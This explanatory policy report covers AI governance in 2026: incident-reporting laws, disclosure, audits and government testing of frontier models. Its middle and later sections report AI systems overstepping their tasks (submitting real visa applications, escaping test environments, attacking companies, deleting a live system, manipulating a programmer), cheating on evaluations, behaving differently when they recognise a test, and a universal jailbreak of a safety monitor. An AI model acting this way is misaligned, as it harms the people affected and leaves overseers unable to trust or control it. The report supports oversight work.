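In late September the heads of six developers signed an accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Trump then announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's preferred term for AI. Its first case came from Anthropic. In May and August a model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode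 itself.

On 9 October the task force responded that AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate remedies. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, and Congress had passed no law on how AI companies should report incidents. A company that stayed silent seems to risk only the administration's anger, though it might take that seriously after the events of June.

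The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. By that count, it has until 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the system for reporting incidents. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

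Two later developments affect who receives the information and how they may use it. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November, said officials at the American institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software company's website. If so, companies would have one less reason to keep quiet, but federal agencies cannot make promises on behalf of a state official such as Bonta.

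### What gives the requests force

Export controls are the strongest instrument the administration has used, but it has also used government purchasing. In March 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation was unlawful and affected only the use of the company's models in contracts with the department. A company that earns little from such contracts can afford to resist. Others may have to join the review as an unofficial condition of doing business with the government, as TechTarget warned after the June order.

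Secrecy also gives officials some leverage, because normally only people with security clearances can see classified test results, and the government decides who gets a clearance. The prospect of a law adds some pressure, as it does with voluntary promises. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), suggested that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

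These threats work best if cooperating makes a company safer from them. The hypothetical company in the previous section could gain $0.46 billion by skipping tests and releasing a model six weeks early. Suppose officials can retaliate by forcing its models offline for two weeks, at a cost of half its sales, or about $0.77 billion. If they do this to 70 percent of companies that skip the review and to none that cooperate, skipping costs an expected $0.54 billion, and the company will take part. But if they also do it to 30 percent of companies that cooperate, skipping adds only 40 percentage points to the risk. Its expected cost falls to $0.31 billion, and the company does better by releasing early. If Anthropic really had approval for Fable, the June letter weakened other developers' reason to follow the government's process, even though it gave them a reason to fear the government.

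### Speed and its price

The main argument for governing this way is speed. Commerce acted a day after Jassy's call, whereas the European Commission had to wait two years after the AI Act entered into force before it could order a provider to do anything. Officials can also reverse a mistake quickly, as they did within weeks in June. The government also knows things that a legislature or a court would struggle to use in public. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorized test. Warner cited this to argue for faster testing before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The NSA has not confirmed the account, but only a government could have run such a test.

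Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The German broadcaster DW noted that the administration had not explained on what grounds it would choose the organizations that could use Mythos. A company left off the list therefore has no stated reason to dispute. Allied governments have the same problem because, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, the framework's criteria for trusted partners are unclear even on whether foreign governments can qualify.

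In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had its own reasons to want such a process that week, but it would also serve the public. Officials who can withdraw a restriction with a post on X can just as easily be lenient with a company they like, and nobody outside the process could tell while the criteria stay secret.

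## What transparency rules reveal and how they support pledges and laws

Outsiders know more about how developers test their models than about how the White House reviews them, partly because California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of their testing. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

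A disclosure rule must specify both what companies disclose and who receives it. If a company publishes how someone got past its filters, other attackers can copy the method, but if it tells only officials, customers and rival developers cannot check whether it keeps its promises.

### What the public can check

A published safety framework mainly lets readers compare a company's later conduct with its stated plans. They can also see whether the framework covers the required subjects and what has changed since the last version. But the framework alone cannot show that the company did what it planned.

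Model reports, which many developers call system cards, fill part of this gap. Each report describes one model, its tests and its safeguards. If a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks, a reader can look for those tests in the model report. Readers can notice a missing test fairly easily, but a badly run test is much harder to detect because reports usually summarize the results without including the questions or the model's answers.

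Under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets from these documents, and details that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require the developer to send that version to the state, so the attorney general would have to suspect a problem and ask for it.

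Europe gives officials more information. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company that signs gives the AI Office its full model report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the report must justify this. The company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans still benefit from California's rule, because anyone can read a report on a company's website.

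### What only officials and insiders see

Large developers also send California summaries of the risks of using their models internally, which only officials with a specific need to know may read. These summaries could give early warning of an accident during testing. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI could have told the state about this in a summary at the end of June, before the attack in July. But SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, not lists of escapes, so OpenAI could probably have left the episode out.

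Employees can reveal things that aren't in any document, such as a manager's decision to cancel a test. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophic harm, they may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate.

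An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action, such as a dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

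These protections are strong but narrow. They do not cover a salesperson who learns of a cancelled test, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists. MultiState notes that New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The EU Code mentions a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy "risk culture".

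### How detection supports a promise

Suppose the two companies from the earlier testing game keep releasing new models. Each earns 3 per release if both test and 2 if both skip testing. If only one skips, it earns 4. They promise each other to test, and if either notices the other skipping, neither ever tests again.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival notices a breach. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the payoff from the next release compared with the current one. The release after that has a weight of δ², and so on. If both companies always test, each expects

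3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If company A skips once, it earns 4 immediately. With probability *q* its rival notices, and A earns 2 from every later release. Otherwise A goes back to earning 3. Skipping once is therefore worth

4 + δ[2*q* + 3(1 − *q*)]/(1 − δ) = 4 + δ(3 − *q*)/(1 − δ)

A keeps its promise if testing is worth at least as much. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ(3 − *q*) = 4 − δ(1 + *q*)

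and therefore

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

The condition is the same if the company plans to skip on every release. If the rival notices every breach (*q* = 1), the promise holds when δ is at least 0.5. If the rival notices only a quarter of them (*q* = 0.25), δ must be at least 0.8. If the rival can't notice any, even a very patient company does better by skipping.

A company that values the next release 10 percent less than the current one has a δ of 0.9. It would keep its promise even if its rival noticed only one breach in nine. But δ also depends on whether the company expects the competition to continue. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the current release will settle the race, its δ falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and its rival would have to notice about 85 percent of breaches. Promises therefore need the most transparency when a company thinks a decisive lead is within reach.

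Disclosure raises *q* only if a company cannot easily fake it. It also has to be clear enough to prevent false alarms, because in this game a single mistaken accusation ends cooperation for good. Real companies would probably ask for an explanation before they stopped cooperating.

### How disclosure supports a law

Disclosure makes regulators more likely to detect and punish a breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their July incidents after judging their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Those documents still gave the Office something specific to ask about.

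A false public statement can also be unlawful in itself. SB 53 bans misleading statements unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that skipped a promised test therefore has to admit a breach or risk committing a second one by hiding it. General consumer law can have a similar effect, as in California's case against OpenAI, which relies partly on the company's assurances about its testing.

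The simplest way for a company to avoid making false statements is to say very little. That is a good reason for laws to require specific disclosures, as SB 53 does for model reports, in addition to punishing companies that lie.

### When a company must report an incident

The three main sets of incident-reporting rules differ in what a company must report and how quickly. The EU column applies only to companies that signed the Code. The AI Act requires others to report "without undue delay".

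| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same events | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights |
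| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| **Clock starts** | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
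| **Follow-up** | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into a clinic's computers and changes a drug dose, which injures a patient. On 1 March the developer's logs give it good reason to believe its model was responsible, and on 20 March an investigation confirms it. New York would require a report by 4 March, and the EU Code by 6 March. California's deadline would be 16 March if the developer "discovered" the incident in the logs, but 4 April if only confirmation counts as discovery. New York's "reasonable belief" wording is better because it gives a company less reason to investigate slowly.

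If the agent had broken into the clinic without hurting anyone, the two state laws would probably not require a report, but the Code would if the breach was serious. The Code also calls for any data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident. These data are useful because accidents with many victims are rare, and officials would otherwise have little to learn from between them. Pilots in the United States have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way.

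### How Brussels learned of the July attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own blog on 16 July, and OpenAI wrote a few days later that its models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*).

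A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Both accounts may be true, since Benifei sits in the Parliament and the Commission may not have passed on what it knew. If so, the legislators who would have to fix a gap in the law still relied on a company's own account, published when the company chose.

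It is less clear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that companies may not have to report future incidents of this kind. One difficulty is that the Act regulates providers of models on the European market. The attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family of models that OpenAI released to the public that month, and a more capable unreleased model. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting.

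OpenAI's later reporting was uneven. The Commission received an incident report about agents that allegedly took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Although the headline refers to an investigation, the spokesman quoted in the article said only that the Commission was monitoring the situation closely. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.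 A template makes reports easier to compare but does not settle when a company must file one.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measure of disclosure, and it covers far more than safety. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with the help of AI agents and checked it by hand.

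The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral's score fell 37 points in a year, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14. Some of the drop in the average may be because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computation and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025.

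Companies often published the results of risk tests but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters for safety because a model trained on a test's harmful requests may refuse those requests but still answer similar ones.

Supporters of disclosure rules expect them to make companies compete on safety. A bill in Congress would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). The index gives some reason to doubt this. Amazon,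 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, a legal minimum would probably do more than publicity. In September 2026, senators proposed a measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

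A high score on the index does not show that a company's models are safe, because companies also earn points for disclosing information about subjects such as energy use. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has made companies more open. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about subjects such as usage policies.

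The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects disclosures under the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without scoring them. Readers can therefore compare how companies describe their practices, but there is no average score like the index's.

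### Why disclosure is not enough

Rost takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others must be able to see what an organization does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Disclosure meets only the first. In Rost's view, the US medical device regulator meets all three: it reviews devices before sale, its advisory committees can question manufacturers, and it can order a recall. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer change anything. It can pass a report to other authorities, which decide whether to act.

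Companies may also disclose selectively. Suppose a developer tries five ways to get weapon instructions from a model, and only the fifth works. If the fifth was not among the assessments in its safety framework, SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to mention it in the model report. A report on the other four tests might be misleading, but California's attorney general would first have to learn that the fifth existed. The attorney general had to investigate to learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents far more often than it had disclosed.

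Secrecy is often justified, however. A rival could use details of how a model was trained, and a thief could use details of how the company protects the weights. Giving the full report only to officials avoids most of this harm, but it helps only if they have time to read it, and the AI Office's small staff may not. The public will get some information from annual incident reports, which start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. California's reports must be anonymous, and there are so few large developers that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to hide which company was involved.

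Even a reader with full access may not be able to judge what a company discloses. Rost points out that a trained statistician could assess COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, if its maker revealed the method. But access to a frontier model's weights and training records does not solve the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Officials can at least ask for information that helps them decide how far to trust the test results. One example in the EU Code is whether the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

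### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifically requires a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI. In October 2026, ARI proposed requiring developers to tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI fears that as AI takes over research, models may improve faster than officials can update their safety standards, with fewer people checking the work.

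ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Developers would send the government a confidential report every three months, and another within four business days of discovering a major change in the share of their research done by AI. ARI based this on the reports that companies listed on American stock exchanges must file. Developers would report figures that an auditor could check, such as how much computing power goes to research that AI does autonomously and what share of the results a human examines. Their own estimates, for example of the researcher time that AI replaces, would only supplement these figures.

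For instance, AI agents at a developer might make 10,000 changes to its training software in a month, and staff might examine 200 of them, or 2 percent. If the agents later make 50,000 changes a month and staff still examine 200, the share falls to 0.4 percent. The drop alone would not prove that oversight had become worse, because staff might be choosing the riskiest changes to examine, but it would give officials a reason to ask whether it had.

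ARI would require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and human oversight. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally prefers public disclosure because it would improve policy and help outside scientists work on safety, but accepts that some information may be suitable only for the government. ARI's division between public and confidential reporting seems reasonable, because a company's allocation of computing power reveals more about its commercial plans than the share of AI work that its staff check does. However, rivals cannot read confidential reports. In terms of the two conditions for compliance, these reports can raise the chance that a regulator punishes a breach, but they do little to raise *q*, the chance that another company notices it.

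Congress is also considering a bipartisan House bill that would help federal evaluators see how well models can do AI research by themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). That would measure what a model can do, whereas ARI's reports would show how much a developer relies on it.

### Private auditors

An auditor with access to a company's records can find what the company left out of its reports. OpenAI included third-party audits in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that these audits would depend on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState.

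ARI agrees that there is no healthy market for such auditors today, so it would begin with government examiners. Once there were enough accredited auditors for a given type of risk, a developer would also choose one to examine it alongside the government. Later, two private auditors could do most of this work, with the developer choosing one and the government assigning the other. The auditors would check only whether a company follows its safety framework, and the government would still decide whether the framework is good enough.

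The arrangement is meant to prevent conflicts of interest like those seen in financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed large debts. ARI would have developers pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, and make auditors rotate. It would also restrict staff moves between auditors and the companies they audit.

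A second auditor can improve detection. If each finds half of all breaches and they work independently, together they find 75 percent. If they tell the rival company about every breach they find, the δ needed to keep the promise in the game falls from about 0.67 to 0.57. The gain is smaller if both use the same tests or rely on the same company records, because they then tend to miss the same breaches. Under ARI's plan, a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, which gives each auditor a reason to be thorough.

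Passing an audit would not protect a developer from lawsuits. This is sensible, because immunity would give companies even more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Auditors might have limited protection from liability at first, while the government examined the same risks, but they would lose it once the public depended mainly on their work. The prospect of losing it could discourage firms from entering the market, since a single missed danger might bankrupt them. ARI therefore does not assume that such a market will develop, and the government would need enough skilled staff to examine every large developer itself.

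## How a national institute tests a model and gets access to it

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has more staff who can test AI models than any other government body. It describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, and its first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 advanced systems. But AISI cannot require a developer to provide a model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees.

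### The test of GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, AISI measured how well the model could hack and tried to break its safeguards. The two organizations already worked together under what AISI calls a voluntary collaboration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarizes the results, including some unfavorable to the company.

OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model. One closely matched the version OpenAI planned to release, and the other refused fewer requests about hacking. Testing only the first might make the model look less capable than it is, because a model that refuses to write an attack program fails the task even if it could have written one. Testers still need the first to learn what ordinary users can get from the model.

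AISI tested the model on narrow tasks, which each test a limited hacking skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range imitates a company's network and has common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords. The attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. AISI let the model process up to 50 million tokens in each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million in each attempt at a range.

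| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert tasks, success on a single attempt** | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
| **Expert tasks, at least one success in five attempts** | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| **32-step range** | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The five-attempt scores and their margins are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15. A four-task difference is weak evidence for ranking the models, and AISI judged GPT-5.5's overall lead on the institute's narrow tasks to be within the margin of error.

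The first two rows also show that the tasks vary in difficulty. If GPT-5.5 had a two-thirds chance of success on every attempt at every task, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 1 − (1/3)^5, or 99.6 percent. Its actual five-attempt score was lower because it failed a few tasks on every attempt.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the range, which matters because an attacker needs only one success. AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once it had a way in. However, the range had no defensive software, and the model failed a second range that simulated an industrial control system.

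AISI also tested the safeguards. GPT-5.5 refuses many requests itself, and OpenAI adds a two-stage monitor. A fast program checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a second model decides whether to block the answer. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that got forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that in 2025 the time needed to find such a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed.

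OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation. According to OpenAI, the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified, but this does not show whether it would also have blocked AISI's.

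The American institute, CAISI, tested GPT-5.5 for hacking and biological risks. It also received a checkpoint that refused less, which its specialists used when the release version would not answer. They found GPT-5.5 only marginally better at hacking than an earlier OpenAI coding model, although it did better than its predecessors on standardized tests.

OpenAI assessed the findings under its own framework and rated GPT-5.5's hacking ability "High" but not "Critical", mainly because in OpenAI's own tests the model found promising flaws in well-defended software without turning any into a complete attack. Neither institute could overrule this rating. AISI published its own account within two weeks of the release, when people were already using the model.

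### What a test can miss

A success proves that a model can do something, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model can complete a range in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of seeing only failures and missing the ability. The tester would need 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is 2.9 billion tokens for one range and one model.

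The less often a model succeeds at a task, the more attempts a tester needs to see it succeed. If the model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, the tester needs 299 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who made 100 attempts with the same model would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

More computing power within each attempt also helps. GPT-5.5 kept improving up to AISI's token limits, so it would probably have scored higher with a higher limit. The institute has to limit its testing at some point, and the developer sets the release date.

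Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer in a file has not shown that it can break into a system, so evaluators have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, examined GPT-5.5 for deception and found clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 22.1 percent of samples, up from 11.7 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model did not deliberately do badly when Apollo gave it a reason to, but in one of these tests about half the samples showed that it suspected what was going on. It may have performed honestly only because it thought someone was checking. Forkast reports that Apollo found such awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from the later GPT-6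 Astra at high reasoning effort, though the conditions may have differed.

Making a test look real is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its operators.

Evaluators have relied partly on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is trying its best, but this evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models and finds that several properties that let people oversee a model are deteriorating. Models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what their written reasoning reveals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI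 Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than they expected.

OpenAI reports the same trend in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It connects the trend to ordinary ways of improving models, such as better initial training, and expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect. If the trend continues, testers will find it harder to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back.

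Even an accurate test measures a model only under laboratory conditions. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* and identified the gap between evaluation and everyday use as the central problem in detecting a loss of control. They cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025. By their account, it instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A test of whether a model can break into a network would not have predicted this. AISI itself calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

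### When AISI's own test went wrong

Government testers can lose control of a model just as companies can. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in a total of 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer.

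AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After disclosing the incident in August, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests.

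These changes may cause tests to underestimate what a model could do for a criminal, because an agent without internet access cannot look up a newly published flaw or download a tool. The disclosure makes it harder for governments to argue that they can run dangerous tests more safely than developers can, although AISI did find the problem in its own records and report it.

### Five public bodies compared

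The British and American institutes run the best-known pre-release tests, but several other governments have created similar bodies. The table compares five of them. The funding figures are from their early days.

| | Main work | Early funding | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom: AISI** | Tests models and safeguards; researches how to control AI | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | More than 30 researchers by May 2024, and many more since | None |
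| **United States: CAISI, since renamed** | Tests for national security risks; develops standards with industry | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Fewer than AISI | None of its own |
| **Japan: AI Safety Institute** | Writes guides to evaluation and adversarial testing; coordinates ministries | Part of a public technology agency | A few dozen in its early years | None |
| **Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute** | Funds and carries out research | C$50 million over five years | A small office that relies heavily on outside scientists | None |
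| **European Union: AI Office** | Supervises providers and evaluates their models | Part of the European Commission | 36 in its evaluation unit in July 2026 | Can require information and access; the Commission can impose fines |

The body with the strongest legal powers has only a small testing team, and the largest testing team has no legal powers. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, yet its institute, CAISI, is smaller than Britain's. Developers may still hesitate to refuse CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export law in June 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

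Japan's and Canada's institutes are less likely to receive an unreleased American model, but they can improve the methods others use. They can also test any model whose weights are public. AISI does this too. In July 2026, it worked with CAISI to assess the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse.

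The institute's work has not changed much since it was renamed. AISI has since published studies of whether chatbots flatter their users, how well they inform voters and how much they raise productivity at work. It also runs an alignment research programme, which had attracted £27 million by February 2026. The clearest loss is work on bias in decisions about jobs or loans, which was never the main subject of AISI's tests.

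The American change, in June 2025, was sharper in tone. Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre became industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The description of its work no longer mentioned broader social harms such as discrimination. The tests of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both fit the new remit.

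The administration has since renamed the centre again, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still lists it among the institute's partners.

The narrower remits probably helped both bodies survive political changes, since few politicians object to testing whether a model can help build a weapon. But a government that treats a model's abilities as a matter of national security has a reason to restrict which foreigners may examine them, including those from allied countries.

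### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a limited group of approved organizations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI did not get to test the model before launch, the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. The news caused concern in the British government, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

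At first, Anthropic's reported decision to skip AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 looked like one company's decision about one model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had given AISI an earlier version of Mythos in April, and that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. AISI had also paused its highest-risk hacking tests at the time, so it might not have been able to examine Mythos 5.1 fully anyway.

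On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names the affected models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all launched on 22 September.

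A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the government also expected to go first "because they're American companies", and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument makes some sense for a model like Mythos 5.1, which few people can use. If a model can find unknown flaws in government networks, officials would want to repair them before anyone else learns of them. The argument is much weaker for a model already on sale, because withholding it from British testers does not stop attackers from using it. It might still apply to special versions that refuse fewer requests. If the policy covered every new model, it did not stop AISI from testing GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, though American officials may have seen those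 first.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Neither company commented publicly on the Politico report.

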